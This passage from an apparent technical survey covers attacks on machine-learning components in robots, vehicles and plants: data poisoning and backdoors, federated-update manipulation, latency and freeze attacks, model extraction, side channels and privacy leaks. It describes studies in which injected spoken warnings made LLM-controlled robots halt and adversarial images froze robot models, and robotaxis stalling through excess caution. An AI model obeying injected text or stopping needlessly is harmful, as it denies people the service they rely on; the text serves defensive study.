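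Other methods look for the trigger or for unusual training examples. Trigger reconstruction searches for a small pattern that reliably changes a model's answer, but Vassilev and colleagues note that it generally assumes a fixed pattern. Searching the training data works better when the attacker has poisoned a lot of it. More fundamentally, Vassilev and colleagues report that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature of the data without assumptions about the attack. For example, a network that has learned to read a yellow sticker as a speed limit has learned the same kind of rule as one that reads a red octagon as a stop sign.

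Time series allow a stronger assumption. Obioma and colleagues prove that, for a forecaster trained on squared error with unlimited data,

*forecast with trigger − natural forecast = E[Δ | history with trigger]*,

where *Δ* is the change that the attacker made to the values following the trigger. If the planted changes are 40, 50 and 60 megawatts after similar histories, the model learns to add 50. The attacker can vary the individual changes but can't let them average out to zero without losing the backdoor, so they leave a common pattern in the data.

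SafeTime, a defence against backdoors, looks for stretches of training data that resemble one another more closely than data from the same hours on different days. It then replaces the suspicious values with estimates from the other data channels before training. The researchers measured a backdoor's effect as its success rate with the trigger minus the rate without it. On traffic, weather and electricity data, SafeTime reduced this effect from as much as 99.8 percentage points to at most 9.6. It still detected 351 of 352 altered channels when the attacker knew the defence and tested each poison against it. But SafeTime assumes that the attacker controls only a minority of the channels and that the altered values can be estimated from the rest. A plant with one flow meter per pipe may lack the redundancy this requires.

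A defender who accepts a less accurate classifier can get a guarantee against a handful of poisoned examples. The defender splits the training data into, say, 50 separate parts, trains a model on each, and has the models vote. Each poisoned example can affect only one model, so if 35 models vote "stop sign" and 15 vote "speed limit", nine poisoned examples can't change the result. Accuracy falls because each model learns from only 2 percent of the data. Voting also does not carry over directly to a robot arm, whose commands are continuous.

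### Federated learning and robust averaging

In federated learning, each device trains on its own data and sends only the change in the model's parameters to a central server. The server averages these updates and sends the new model back. This lets a car maker train a model on video from a whole fleet without collecting the video, although the updates can still leak information about the data. Poisoning is easier because the server can't inspect the data behind an update.

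With *n* devices and updates *uᵢ*, the new model is

*θ_new = θ + (1/n) Σᵢ uᵢ*.

A compromised device that knows roughly what the others will send can choose the average update. For example, if nine devices send an update of 1 for some parameter and a tenth sends −19, the average becomes −1. Vassilev and colleagues call this attack model replacement or boosting.

The server can limit the size of each update. If it cuts everything to between −2 and 2, the tenth device can lower the average only to 0.7. It can also use the median, or drop the most extreme updates before averaging. These robust rules work well when honest devices agree, but honest devices in cyber-physical systems often don't. Cars in snow and cars in the desert may need opposite corrections, as may new pumps and worn ones:

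| Updates received | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Nine honest devices send 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, and one compromised device sends −19 | −1 | 1 |
| Five honest devices send 1, four honest devices send −1 | 0.11 | 1 |
| The same, and two compromised devices send −1 | −0.09 | −1 |

In the third row, the median does not reflect the four honest devices, and the resulting model may serve snowy regions badly even without an attack. In the fourth row, two compromised devices reverse the median while sending exactly what honest devices send, but the mean barely changes. A rule that excludes outliers has the same problem, because it may discard data from the only cars that have driven in snow.

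Attackers can also shape their updates to stay within whatever limits the server checks, and Vassilev and colleagues report that this defeats many robust rules. Limiting update sizes and adding noise helps somewhat but usually reduces accuracy. However, an attacker usually needs to control a large share of the devices to ruin a model for everyone. A backdoor takes fewer, but it mostly fades if the compromised devices do not take part regularly, unless the attacker places it in parameters that normal training hardly changes.

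### Supplied models, signatures and records

A company that buys or downloads a model also gets any backdoor in it. The supplier may have put the backdoor there, or may not know about it because it came with the training data or an earlier model. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that manipulates the random numbers used in training, without changing the data or the model's design. This can lower accuracy on classes the attacker chooses. Randomness also makes models harder to check. A buyer who repeats the training with the same data will usually get different parameters, so a mismatch doesn't prove tampering. Vassilev and colleagues consider protection against poisoned data and models from suppliers a critical open problem.

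Digital signatures expose any change made to a model file after signing, for example on a download server. The maker computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. The operator's software recomputes the fingerprint and checks the signature before loading the model. This check does not detect a backdoor that was in the file before signing, or bits that flip in memory after loading.

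A bill of materials lists the base model, datasets and training software that went into a product, along with their versions. If a public base model turns out to be compromised, a plant operator can use the list to quickly identify which robots depend on it. The list can't reveal a backdoor, and an entry such as "camera data, various sources" is too vague to help much once someone finds one.

Data provenance is a record of which device produced each piece of training data, when it did so, and every later processing step. If engineers discover that a meter has been compromised since March, they can use this record to remove its readings since then and retrain the model. Vassilev and colleagues describe a related method, poison forensics, that traces a model's misbehaviour back to the training examples that caused it.

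Even a perfect record can't show whether someone manipulated the conditions that a genuine sensor measured. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models* (Alfeld, Zhu and Barford, 2016) gives the example of a paper mill that wants to influence a forecast of electricity demand. The mill can raise its consumption by turning on heaters or lower it by making less paper, and its meter readings will still be accurate and validly signed. Despite the title, the attack alters the recent inputs of a model that has already been trained, but the same readings could later enter its training data. The mill has to pay for the extra electricity or lose production, and that cost limits the manipulation more than any signature could.

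### Poisoning outside the laboratory

All the attacks on robots, forecasts and grids described here are experiments by researchers. Vassilev and colleagues list three real cases of poisoning, none of them in a cyber-physical system. In 2016, Twitter users took less than 24 hours to teach Microsoft's chatbot Tay to misbehave. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Someone also submitted many similar samples of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, to make the service misclassify that family.

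In each case, the model kept learning from data that anyone could submit. Most control systems are not that open, and Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker has to influence training. The closest counterpart would be a model that retrains automatically on data from roadside sensors, home meters or customers' cars.

The lack of known cases in physical systems is some evidence that such attacks are rare, but this evidence is weaker for backdoors than for other kinds of poisoning. A backdoored robot passes its tests and works normally until someone shows it the trigger. If it then puts a part in the wrong place, the operator will probably log it as an ordinary error, since these robots make many of them anyway.

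## Availability when models are slow, stalled or too cautious

A controller always acts on a view of the world that is slightly out of date. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), a car travels 1 metre if its perception software takes 50 milliseconds, and 10 metres if it takes 500. With speed *v*, delay *t* and braking deceleration *b*, the distance the car needs to stop is

*s = vt + v²/(2b)*.

If *b* is 6 metres per second squared, this comes to 34 metres with the short delay and 43 with the long one. The car with the short delay stops before reaching a pedestrian 40 metres ahead. The car with the long delay hits the pedestrian at about 23 km/h, even though its network's output was also correct.

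Delays can also accumulate. Suppose a camera delivers 30 images a second, which leaves 33 milliseconds to process each one, but the network needs 40. After ten seconds, the network is two seconds behind unless the software skips images.

Engineers define availability as

*MTTF/(MTTF + MTTR)*,

where MTTF is the mean time to failure and MTTR the mean time to repair. An ordinary uptime monitor would not count late answers as failures, but a control loop has to.

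Halving the repair time improves availability as much as doubling the time between failures. In a 2025 survey of more than 330 industrial security professionals by SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, almost one in five incidents took over a month to remediate fully. If a plant lost a function for a month every five years, that function would be available 98.4 percent of the time, compared with 99.95 percent if the repair took a day. Downtime may be shorter than the remediation time, because a plant can often restart before the clean-up is complete.

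### Inputs that create extra work

In 2021 Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge examples, inputs designed to make a model use as much time and energy as possible. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that these inputs often increased language models' time and energy use about thirtyfold, and that one raised an online translator's response time from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. The effect on image models was much weaker. A later study found at most about 3 percent more energy use in image classifiers and could not reproduce the original results.

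A network takes a nearly fixed time to process images of a fixed size, so attempts to slow a car's camera system mostly target the steps that follow. A detector typically proposes several overlapping boxes for each object, and a step called non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. In the worst case, this step compares every pair of boxes, which takes *n(n − 1)/2* comparisons for *n* boxes. An attack called Groundswell altered images to increase the number of boxes from 101 to 19,000, which raises the worst case from about 5,000 comparisons to 180 million. Total processing time rose only from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds on a desktop graphics processor. According to *Overload* (2023), this step takes negligible time on high-end processors but significant time on small devices.

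Attacks on the tracker can cause longer delays. The tracker compares every object it already follows with every new detection. If it keeps unmatched objects for 30 frames and the detector can report 500 objects per frame, up to 15,000 false objects can accumulate. *SlowTrack* (2023) exploits this with altered camera images, and *SlowPerception* (2024) does so by projecting patterns into the scene. *CP-FREEZER* (2025) uses manipulated messages to attack vehicles that share lidar data by radio.

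Gu and colleagues collected the measured delays. The last column shows how far a car travels in the added time at 20 metres per second:

| Attack | Where measured | Processing time | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundswell, whole detector | Desktop graphics processor | 15.2 → 41.4 ms | 0.5 m |
| *SlowTrack*, tracking only | Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and vehicles | 3.3 → 139.9 ms | 2.7 m |
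| *SlowPerception*, whole camera pipeline | Physical projection, with driving simulated | 2.5 s on average under attack | Up to 50 m |
| CP-FREEZER, shared lidar data | Test vehicles | Over 3 s per frame under attack | About 60 m or more |

In a simulator, SlowTrack caused a car to crash about 95 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for earlier attacks. Delay may not be the only reason, because on the Jetson the attack also reduced a standard tracking score from 57 to 1. The car would probably have driven badly even if the results had arrived on time.

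Attackers can also build the slowdown into the model. In one experiment, flipping 31 bits in a detector's parameters slowed it by up to 71.6 milliseconds. In battery-powered sensors, the main harm is higher energy use. A poisoned model in one study used about four times the normal energy, which could shorten a two-year battery life to six months if the model accounts for most of the consumption. Removing less useful parameters lowered energy use to about 1.3 times the normal level but also reduced accuracy somewhat.

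### When a slower model makes the system fail

A large slowdown in one stage may hardly matter to the whole system. If a stage normally takes a share *f* of the total time and an attack slows it by a factor *A*, Gu and colleagues calculate that the whole pipeline slows by

*1 + f(A − 1)*.

SlowTrack slowed tracking 454-fold on average but the whole camera pipeline only 28-fold, which is consistent with tracking normally taking about 6 percent of the pipeline's running time. If such a pipeline normally takes 50 milliseconds and has a 100-millisecond deadline, an attack has to slow tracking about 18-fold before the pipeline misses the deadline.

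EVADE, an independent evaluation, casts doubt on many published attacks on non-maximum suppression. Monteuuis and colleagues tested four of them on 15 versions of a popular detector family. The attacks did not transfer between versions or sizes, so an attacker would need to know the exact model. The researchers also concluded that no achievable number of boxes could delay a graphics processor by even 100 milliseconds. On an ordinary processor, the attacks could reach a two-second limit with an older detector but stayed below half a second with a newer one, which passes fewer boxes to the suppression step.

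Some newer detectors don't use non-maximum suppression, but this moves the problem to the tracker. *TrackFlood* (2026) attacked three such detectors on a Jetson. Faint image changes left detection time unchanged but slowed the whole pipeline by 9 to 47 percent with a common tracker, though every frame still met its 33-millisecond deadline. With changes four times as strong, one pipeline became more than 13 times slower and missed every deadline.

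### Caps and time budgets

A time budget gives each stage a share of the total deadline. To keep within it, the software can limit how many objects a stage processes, but the limit has to apply before the slow step. EVADE reduced the number of detections one detector could report from 300 to 10. This keeps the tracker from receiving too many new objects in a single frame, but it saves no time in non-maximum suppression, because the software applies the limit only after comparing the boxes.

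TrackShield, a defence built into the tracker, limits the number of objects before the tracker compares them and removes likely false ones. On the Jetson, it cut tracking time under SlowTrack from 139.9 to 6.3 milliseconds and the share of frames that missed a 50-millisecond deadline from 100 to 0.7 percent. It did not restore tracking accuracy. With a different tracker, which also compares the appearance of objects, processing still took almost 11 seconds because the appearance step ran before TrackShield limited the number of objects.

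Caps work without recognising an attack, but they can discard real objects. In the *TrackFlood* experiments, the cap that restored normal speed for one detector let through only 42 percent of its genuine detections. A cap that keeps the most confident detections might also drop a half-hidden pedestrian and keep a false car detected with higher confidence.

*Can't Slow me Down* (2024) instead trains detectors to produce fewer false boxes. On a smaller Jetson, this raised the speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames a second, but training does not guarantee a maximum processing time. Some defences against wrong outputs make delays worse. Yin and Zhang point out that cleaning each image before a robot's model processes it can take too long for real-time control.

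### Images that make a robot stand still

A vision-language-action model can also stop a robot while running at full speed, because its possible outputs include one that means "do nothing" or "the movement is finished". Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FreezeVLA*, looked for small image changes *δ* that make the model choose this output whatever the instruction *p*:

*min over δ of max over p: l(h(x + δ, p), freeze)*, subject to *‖δ‖ ≤ ε*.

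The inner part of the attack searches for wordings that keep the robot moving, and the outer part changes the image until even those wordings fail to move it. No colour value changed by more than 4 steps on a scale of 255. On images from simulated tasks, the attack froze OpenVLA 95 percent of the time, SpatialVLA 73 percent and π0 60 percent. Random noise of the same strength froze OpenVLA 8 percent of the time and never froze the other two.

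Freezing a robot also keeps the attack working, because the camera's view stays the same. When an attack makes an arm move wrongly, the camera often moves too, and the altered image soon stops matching the view. A frozen robot may also look as if it has finished its task, so nobody comes to help. A timer that raises an alarm when a task makes no progress would detect the freeze without any knowledge of the attack.

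The attacker in these tests knew the whole model and edited its camera images directly, which normally requires breaking into the system. Han and colleagues stopped a real robot arm with a printed patch, which is better evidence of a physical threat, although they demonstrated it on only one task.

### The safe response as a target

Many systems stop when they are in doubt, and this can be easy to exploit. Suppose a missed danger costs *C*, an unnecessary stop costs *S*, and the system estimates the probability of danger as *p*. Stopping is the better choice if *pC > (1 − p)S*, or

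*p > S/(S + C)*.

If a missed danger is 1,000 times as harmful as an unnecessary stop, the system should stop as soon as the probability of danger, *p*, exceeds 0.1 percent. To cause a stop, an attacker therefore only has to raise *p* above this low threshold, for example by adding a false object to the lidar data.

In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) used short safety warnings to disrupt a simulated household robot. The robot's language model received camera images and a transcript of nearby speech, and they added warnings of up to about five words to the transcript. Across four models and seven sets of defensive instructions, the most effective single phrase, a direct order to stop, worked 34 percent of the time. Warnings about hazards that a camera could check mostly failed, but a warning about an overheating motor, which no camera can confirm,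 worked 11 percent of the time. In longer conversations, the attacks worked up to 98 percent of the time. Two different warnings worked better than the same one twice, probably because the models treated them as independent evidence.

Instructions to distrust such warnings also made the robots ignore real dangers. Some defended robots no longer stopped but kept acknowledging the warning or calling for help, so they still did not complete the task. Sending the operator's commands through a separate text channel reduced the success rate of single warnings from 5–14 percent to 2–4 percent. A physical emergency button would let people nearby stop the robot without relying on the transcript.

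Caution can also interrupt a plant's service. In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline shut down a major US fuel pipeline for several days after ransomware hit its business computers, although the attackers had not taken over the pipeline's controls. If a plant stopped whenever a learned detector raised an alarm, attackers would have an easier way to shut it down, and false alarms would shut it down even without an attack.

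### Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut

Stopping is a safe response only if the stationary machine doesn't create a hazard. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights with their hazard lights flashing, and others in the middle of intersections. Waymo later told the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees robotaxi services, that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

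The cars were designed to treat dark signals as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes sent requests for a remote employee to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

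Such a backlog can grow quickly. If 20 employees each need 30 seconds per request, they can answer 40 a minute. Cars seldom wait long when 30 requests arrive each minute, but at 60 the queue grows by 20 cars a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the last will wait another seven and a half minutes. Each waiting car can also block others, which may then need help.

Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and returned them to its depots in waves. It then began giving the whole fleet information about regional outages. At a city hearing, a Waymo manager said cars would no longer need to contact remote staff at dark signals during such an outage, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The company also promised better emergency procedures and more training for first responders.

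The backlog may not be the full explanation. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also knocked out cellular networks. A legal scholar's analysis at Stanford CIS noted that the cars could not have received any help without wireless connections, but called this speculation. Both problems could have occurred in different parts of the city, and they call for different remedies because more staff would shorten a queue but could not help a disconnected car.

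The extent of the harm is also uncertain. Waymo told the commission that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances" (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026)). San Francisco reported three events in which robotaxis directly affected the fire department's response, and long waits for emergency dispatchers who called the company, but the city said its own records were incomplete. The time to repair a driverless car includes the time it takes someone to reach it. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, city officials and Waymo agreed that the company relied too much on first responders to move disabled cars.

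The update removes a bottleneck, but it also removes a human check at intersections where other drivers may not take turns. Police directed traffic by hand at some intersections during the outage, and one of Waymo's November 2026 recalls concerned cars that did not stay stopped in such situations. The recall may be unrelated to the outage update, but it shows why a car should not simply become more decisive at dark signals.

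### Later stoppages and what they have in common

On 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. A traffic police officer cited by Reuters (2026) said at least 100 cars were affected, and police blamed a "system failure". Police reported no injuries, but videos showed other vehicles running into stopped robotaxis, and some passengers were stuck for hours (Wang, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*). Experts quoted by Internet Info Agency (2026) suspected a broken communication link, but this was not an official finding.

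Around 4 July 2026, Waymo cars again blocked traffic in San Francisco, this time because they had run out of charge (Popa, 2026, in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). No report attributes any of these stoppages to an attack.

Average availability is a poor measure of the risk that many cars fail at once. If each of 1,000 cars is out of service 0.1 percent of the time, independently of the others, about one car is stopped at any moment. If they all fail together, the average is the same, but all 1,000 block the streets for almost nine hours a year. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require some proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake. That is a sensible test because an earthquake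 could cut power and communications while many cars need help.

### Cloud links and local fallback

A function that needs several services at once is less available than any of them. If a car's computer and its network connection each work 99.9 percent of the time, remote staff respond in time in 99 percent of cases, and failures are independent, all three are available 98.8 percent of the time. Failures aren't independent in a power cut, which can both disable the network and multiply the requests to remote staff.

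An attacker can also overload a cloud service without sending it any requests. Some devices process easy images themselves and send those with uncertain results to a larger model in the cloud. Gu and colleagues describe GateDrain, an attack that slightly alters images to make the device's results less certain. The share of images sent to the cloud rose from 46 to almost 100 percent, roughly doubling the cloud's work. In a simulated service near its capacity, the slowest 1 percent of other users' requests then took about ten times as long.

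Queueing theory explains why a doubling can do so much damage. If requests arrive at random at a rate *λ* and a server can process *μ* per second, the average response time in a standard model is

*1/(μ − λ)*.

A server that can process 100 requests a second responds in 18 milliseconds on average when 45 requests arrive each second, but in 333 milliseconds when 97 arrive.

The remedy is to limit requests and let the device use its own answer when the cloud is at capacity. In one test with a flood of requests from many fake accounts, a limit on total requests cut the delay for the slowest 1 percent of legitimate requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But the limit also rejected 52 percent of legitimate requests from users who had not logged in, up from 3 percent, and lowered overall accuracy from 89.7 to 85.5 percent.

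A vehicle's local fallback also has to get it to a safe place to stop. A car that loses its connection could drive slowly to the next kerb, using a simpler backup controller if its main software has failed. It needs enough sensors, computing power and battery charge to get there.

### Operating a plant by hand

In many plants the last fallback is a person who reads gauges and opens valves by hand. Automation weakens this fallback. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that operators who rarely control a process lose the skill to do so, yet have to take over when something unusual has happened. A learned controller may make taking over even harder if operators cannot tell why it chose its last settings.

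The number of staff matters as much as their skill. Suppose a plant employs 16 operators and normally has four on duty, but needs 12 on duty to run manually. It can get through the first day by calling in off-duty operators. To continue in 12-hour shifts, it needs at least 24 trained operators, and more to allow for days off. A short drill can therefore succeed even if the plant could not run manually for a week.

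Remote specialists may not be able to help. SANS found that industrial plants still depend heavily on remote connections, which are also the most common way in for attackers. An operator who disconnects them to contain an attack may lose access to the supplier who knows how to repair the model. Only 14 percent of the survey's respondents felt fully prepared for emerging threats, though that covers more than being able to run their plants by hand. A plant could test this ability more directly by switching off the model and the outside connections during a planned exercise and measuring how long staff can keep the process within its limits.

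## Confidentiality of training data, models and operating data

The outside connections that suppliers use to maintain a plant also carry data out of it. A system with learned components must keep three things confidential: the training data, the model itself, and what live sensor readings reveal about people or a plant. An attacker needs different access to target each one, and protecting one may not protect the others.

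### Membership inference

Membership inference determines whether particular data were in a model's training set. It works because models usually make smaller errors on examples they trained on. The attacker trains imitations of the target, called shadow models, some with the data in question and some without, and records their errors. If the target's own error is *s*, the attacker computes

*p(s | data in the training set) / p(s | data not in it)*.

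Suppose the shadow models' errors average 5 with the data and 7 without, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A target error of 5.2 then gives a ratio of about 5. That is weak evidence, but one person usually contributes many records, and the attacker can multiply the ratios for those records. A thousand records with a ratio of 1.01 each give a product of about 21,000. Overlapping stretches of the same series are not independent, so in practice the evidence grows more slowly.

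*Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (Johansson, Olsson and colleagues, 2025) tested such attacks on models that forecast patients' brain signals and customers' electricity use. The attacker could query the model, knew its design and training procedure, and already had the data in question. The table gives the best result against the more accurate of two forecasters, at a false positive rate of zero for whole persons and 0.1 percent for single records.

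| What the attack identifies | Shadow models trained partly on the people tested | Shadow models trained only on other people |
|---|---|---|
| Patient, brain signals | 100% | 42% |
| Customer, electricity use | 73% | 13% |
| Single record, brain signals | 23% | 2.4% |
| Single record, electricity use | 6.7% | 0.9% |

A developer who checked only single records would badly underestimate the risk to a person. But each model was trained on only 20 people, and the 73 percent figure varied by about 20 percentage points between runs. Models trained on larger groups leaked less, so a forecasting model trained on a million customers probably reveals much less about each. The paper calls the electricity customers households, but it kept only customers whose loads were far above a home's, so many were probably businesses.

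Membership alone may also reveal little. Knowing that a home was in a power company's dataset tells an attacker almost nothing. Membership reveals more if everyone in the dataset has the same illness. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Time-Series Models* (2024) gives a patient's heart recording as an example of the data at risk.

### Model inversion

Model inversion works backwards from a model's output to its inputs or to typical training examples. Suppose a model estimates a plant's power use in megawatts as

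*P = 3 + 0.1T + 8f*,

where *T* is the outdoor temperature in degrees Celsius and *f* is 1 when a furnace is running and 0 otherwise. A competitor who has the model, sees the plant draw 12 megawatts and knows that it is 10 degrees outside can solve for *f* = 1. If the model is typically off by 1 megawatt, the furnace still stands out, but a pump that uses 0.2 megawatts would not.

*Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) shows that an attacker with only a person's name and access to a face recognition model can recover a recognisable image of that person's face. Such attacks reveal most when each output corresponds to one person. Inverting the output "home with electric heating" would produce a load curve typical of thousands of homes, which reveals little about any one of them.

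### Reconstruction from federated updates

In federated learning, the parameter changes that devices send to the server can reveal the data behind them. Take a small forecaster,

*ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b*,

trained on the squared error *(ŷ − y)²*. The gradient, which tells the server how to change the parameters, is *g = 2(ŷ − y)* for *b*, and *gx₁* and *gx₂* for the two weights. Suppose a home used 3 and 5 kilowatts in the past two hours and then 6, and both weights are 0.5 and *b* is 0. The forecast is 4, so the device sends −4, −12 and −20. The server divides the last two numbers by the first and gets 3 and 5. It can then compute the forecast and work out that *y* was 6.

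*TS-Inverse* (Meijer, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same division works for a whole layer of a neural network if the device trained on only one example. With several examples, the server receives only an average. In that case, it can start from an invented series, compute the update that series would produce, and adjust the series until the computed update matches the one it received. TS-Inverse narrows the search by using knowledge about the data, for instance that electricity use tends to repeat daily.

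Each example covered two days of half-hourly readings from London smart meters. The reconstruction was practically exact with one example and a simple fully connected network. A temporal convolutional network, which is more complex, was harder to invert. Without the extra knowledge about the data, the average relative error in the reconstructed inputs was 21 percent for one example, 28 percent for two and 78 percent for four.

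The attacker here is the server, which follows the protocol but inspects what it receives. It has the model, the training settings, similar data from elsewhere, and each device's update after a single training step. Devices that train on many examples before sending an update are harder to attack. A cryptographic protocol called secure aggregation gives more protection by revealing only the sum of all updates to the server. But this conflicts with the defences against poisoning, because the server needs the individual updates to take their median.

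### Readings that outlast the plant's records

A plant may overwrite its temperature, pressure and flow readings after a month. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that a model trained on such short-lived readings may store them statistically for much longer. The bearing detector's alarm limit, three standard deviations above its average, shows how much the temperature normally varied, even if no logs from that period exist. A range check that stores the highest flow in the training data preserves that reading exactly.

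Most individual readings leave little trace in a trained model, since an average over a million values reveals almost nothing about any one of them. The confidential information that persists is usually a pattern, such as how a plant runs a particular process. Deleting the logs does not remove this pattern from the model. The operator would have to retrain without the readings and destroy every old copy of the model, including those held by suppliers.

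### Copying a model through queries

A linear model with *d* inputs has *d* weights and one constant, so *d* + 1 well-chosen queries determine it completely. Take the distance controller with a fixed set point of 60 metres:

*a = 0.1(d − 60) + 0.5(v_ahead − v)*.

The model has three inputs, so an attacker can recover its weights and set point with four queries. With all inputs at zero, it returns −6. Changing one input at a time to 1 gives −5.9 for the gap, −5.5 for the speed of the car ahead and −6.5 for the car's own speed. The differences from the first output are the weights, which can be used with that output to calculate the set point. Rounding outputs to the nearest 0.5 would hide the change from −6 to −5.9, but an attacker could compare gaps of 0 and 100 metres instead.

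*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) applied this to simple classifiers that return a probability *p*. In logistic regression, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) is a linear function of the inputs, so *d* + 1 queries are again enough. If the service returns only a label, the attacker must search for points where the label changes. Ten queries locate such a point to within a thousandth of the search range.

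Many neural networks are also linear within a small neighbourhood around any input. But a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the same method would take 150,529 queries for one neighbourhood, and a network has an enormous number of neighbourhoods. Attackers therefore usually use the target's outputs to train a substitute model that imitates its behaviour without recovering its parameters. Limiting queries slows this down but can't protect a model inside a product that the attacker owns.

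### Power use and radiation

A side channel is a physical effect of a computation that reveals something about it. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) lists power use, electromagnetic radiation, timing, light and sound as examples. A chip's power use depends slightly on the numbers it processes, so an attacker who knows the input can predict the power use for each possible value of a weight and see which prediction fits the measurements best. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values.

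In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) attacked Google's Edge TPU, a small chip that runs neural networks inside devices. They recovered the design of each layer, including its type, size and activation function, but not its weights. The attack needs physical access to the chip while it is running. The researchers removed the cooling fan and heat sink to bring an electromagnetic probe close to the chip. They also had to run their own models on the same device and feed inputs of the right size to the target model, but they did not need its outputs.

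For each layer, they ran up to 5,530 candidate designs and picked the one whose radiation best matched the target's. Working layer by layer keeps the search manageable, since a 28-layer network requires about 155,000 candidates instead of the 5,530²⁸ needed to try every combination. One layer took about three hours, so this network would take three and a half days, and the largest one tested, with 242 layers, would take about a month.

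The method averaged 99.91 percent accuracy across 18 networks and made no errors on 14 of them. On one of the others, it found 963 nodes in a layer that had 965. These figures assume that the attacker correctly guesses how the network's branches connect. The researchers could test such guesses for layers that add two branches together, but not for layers that place them side by side.

Other attacks recover information that TPUXtract does not. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2025) used electromagnetic measurements to recover model weights from graphics processors in edge devices. *Leaking at the Edge* (Pankner, Gnad and colleagues) recovered the inputs that an Edge TPU was processing, so electromagnetic radiation can expose operating data as well as the model.

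Kurian and colleagues suggest adding dummy operations or randomly reordering computations so that the side-channel signal no longer lines up with the model's layers. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) adds side-channel protection to existing Edge TPUs. Dummy operations take time, so they leave a control loop less time to meet its deadline.

### From a black-box attack to a white-box one

An attacker with a full copy of a neural network can calculate in one backward pass how every input value affects the output. Without a copy, the attacker can measure this by changing one value at a time, but that takes as many queries as for the linear model, over 150,000 for a single image. Better black-box methods exist, but they can still need very many queries, as Han and colleagues' attack on robot models did.

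A copy of the model also lets the attacker test attacks without alerting the operator. Each failed attempt against a plant's real anomaly detector may raise an alarm. With a copy, the attacker can discard thousands of failures and send the plant only the false readings that the copy accepted. Limits on queries to the real detector do not prevent this testing, because the attacker queries only the copy.

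An attacker who knows only the model's design, for example from using TPUXtract, can mount a grey-box attack but still has to recover the weights or train a substitute of the same design. An operator who discovers a theft can retrain the model, but attacks developed on the old version may still work. For example, adversarial patches computed on the public robot model OpenVLA also worked against a fine-tuned variant.

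### What meters, cameras and robots disclose

Electricity readings can show when people are at home and which appliances they use. Johansson and colleagues cite earlier work that inferred even employment status from detailed readings. How much a meter reveals depends on how often it reports. A 2-kilowatt kettle that runs for three minutes stands out in one-minute readings. It adds 0.4 kilowatts to a 15-minute average and only 0.1 to an hourly one, where it is easy to miss.

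Readings from two flow meters in a factory can reveal a recipe. If 3 litres of one ingredient and 1 litre of another enter a mixer each second, the ratio is 3 to 1. A robot's cameras record faces, screens and documents whether or not the robot needs them for its task. Encryption hides the picture but not the amount of data. Compressed video of a moving scene usually takes more data than video of an empty room, so an eavesdropper may be able to tell when someone is there.

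It can be hard to establish what data a machine sends, as a dispute over Unitree's G1, a Chinese humanoid robot, shows. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, recorded ten minutes of the robot's traffic on 9 September 2025. Every 300 seconds, it sent about 4.5 kilobytes of data on its battery, its orientation, the torque and temperature of every joint, and the software services it was running. The full report, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), states that the robot sent the data to servers in China without notifying its user.

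Joint torque reveals a robot's workload as well as its health. For example, if the torque at the shoulder rises by 7.8 newton-metres while the hand is 40 centimetres away horizontally, the robot has picked up about 2 kilograms. An outsider who saw one reading every five minutes could learn when the robot works and roughly how hard, but could not follow its movements.

The paper calls the robot a surveillance "trojan horse", which goes beyond its evidence. The robot's cameras, microphones and lidar made data available on the local network, but the researchers could not confirm that any of it left the robot. They also measured about 1 megabit per second on the main connection, thousands of times the average rate needed for the status messages, and did not explain the difference. The higher rate could have been a short burst, or the robot could have been sending something else. The lead author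 works for Alias Robotics, a security company that develops the kind of defence the paper recommends.

Unitree said on 29 September 2025 that its robots work offline by default. Once a customer authorises a connection, the robots may send basic information, such as their serial number and health status, to servers in Singapore or the customer's country (Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025)). Unitree's account matches the researchers' on the status data but not on consent or the servers' location. A year later, Humanoid.guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* (2026) reported that no independent audit had settled the disagreement. By then, the US communications regulator had put Unitree on its list of national security risks.

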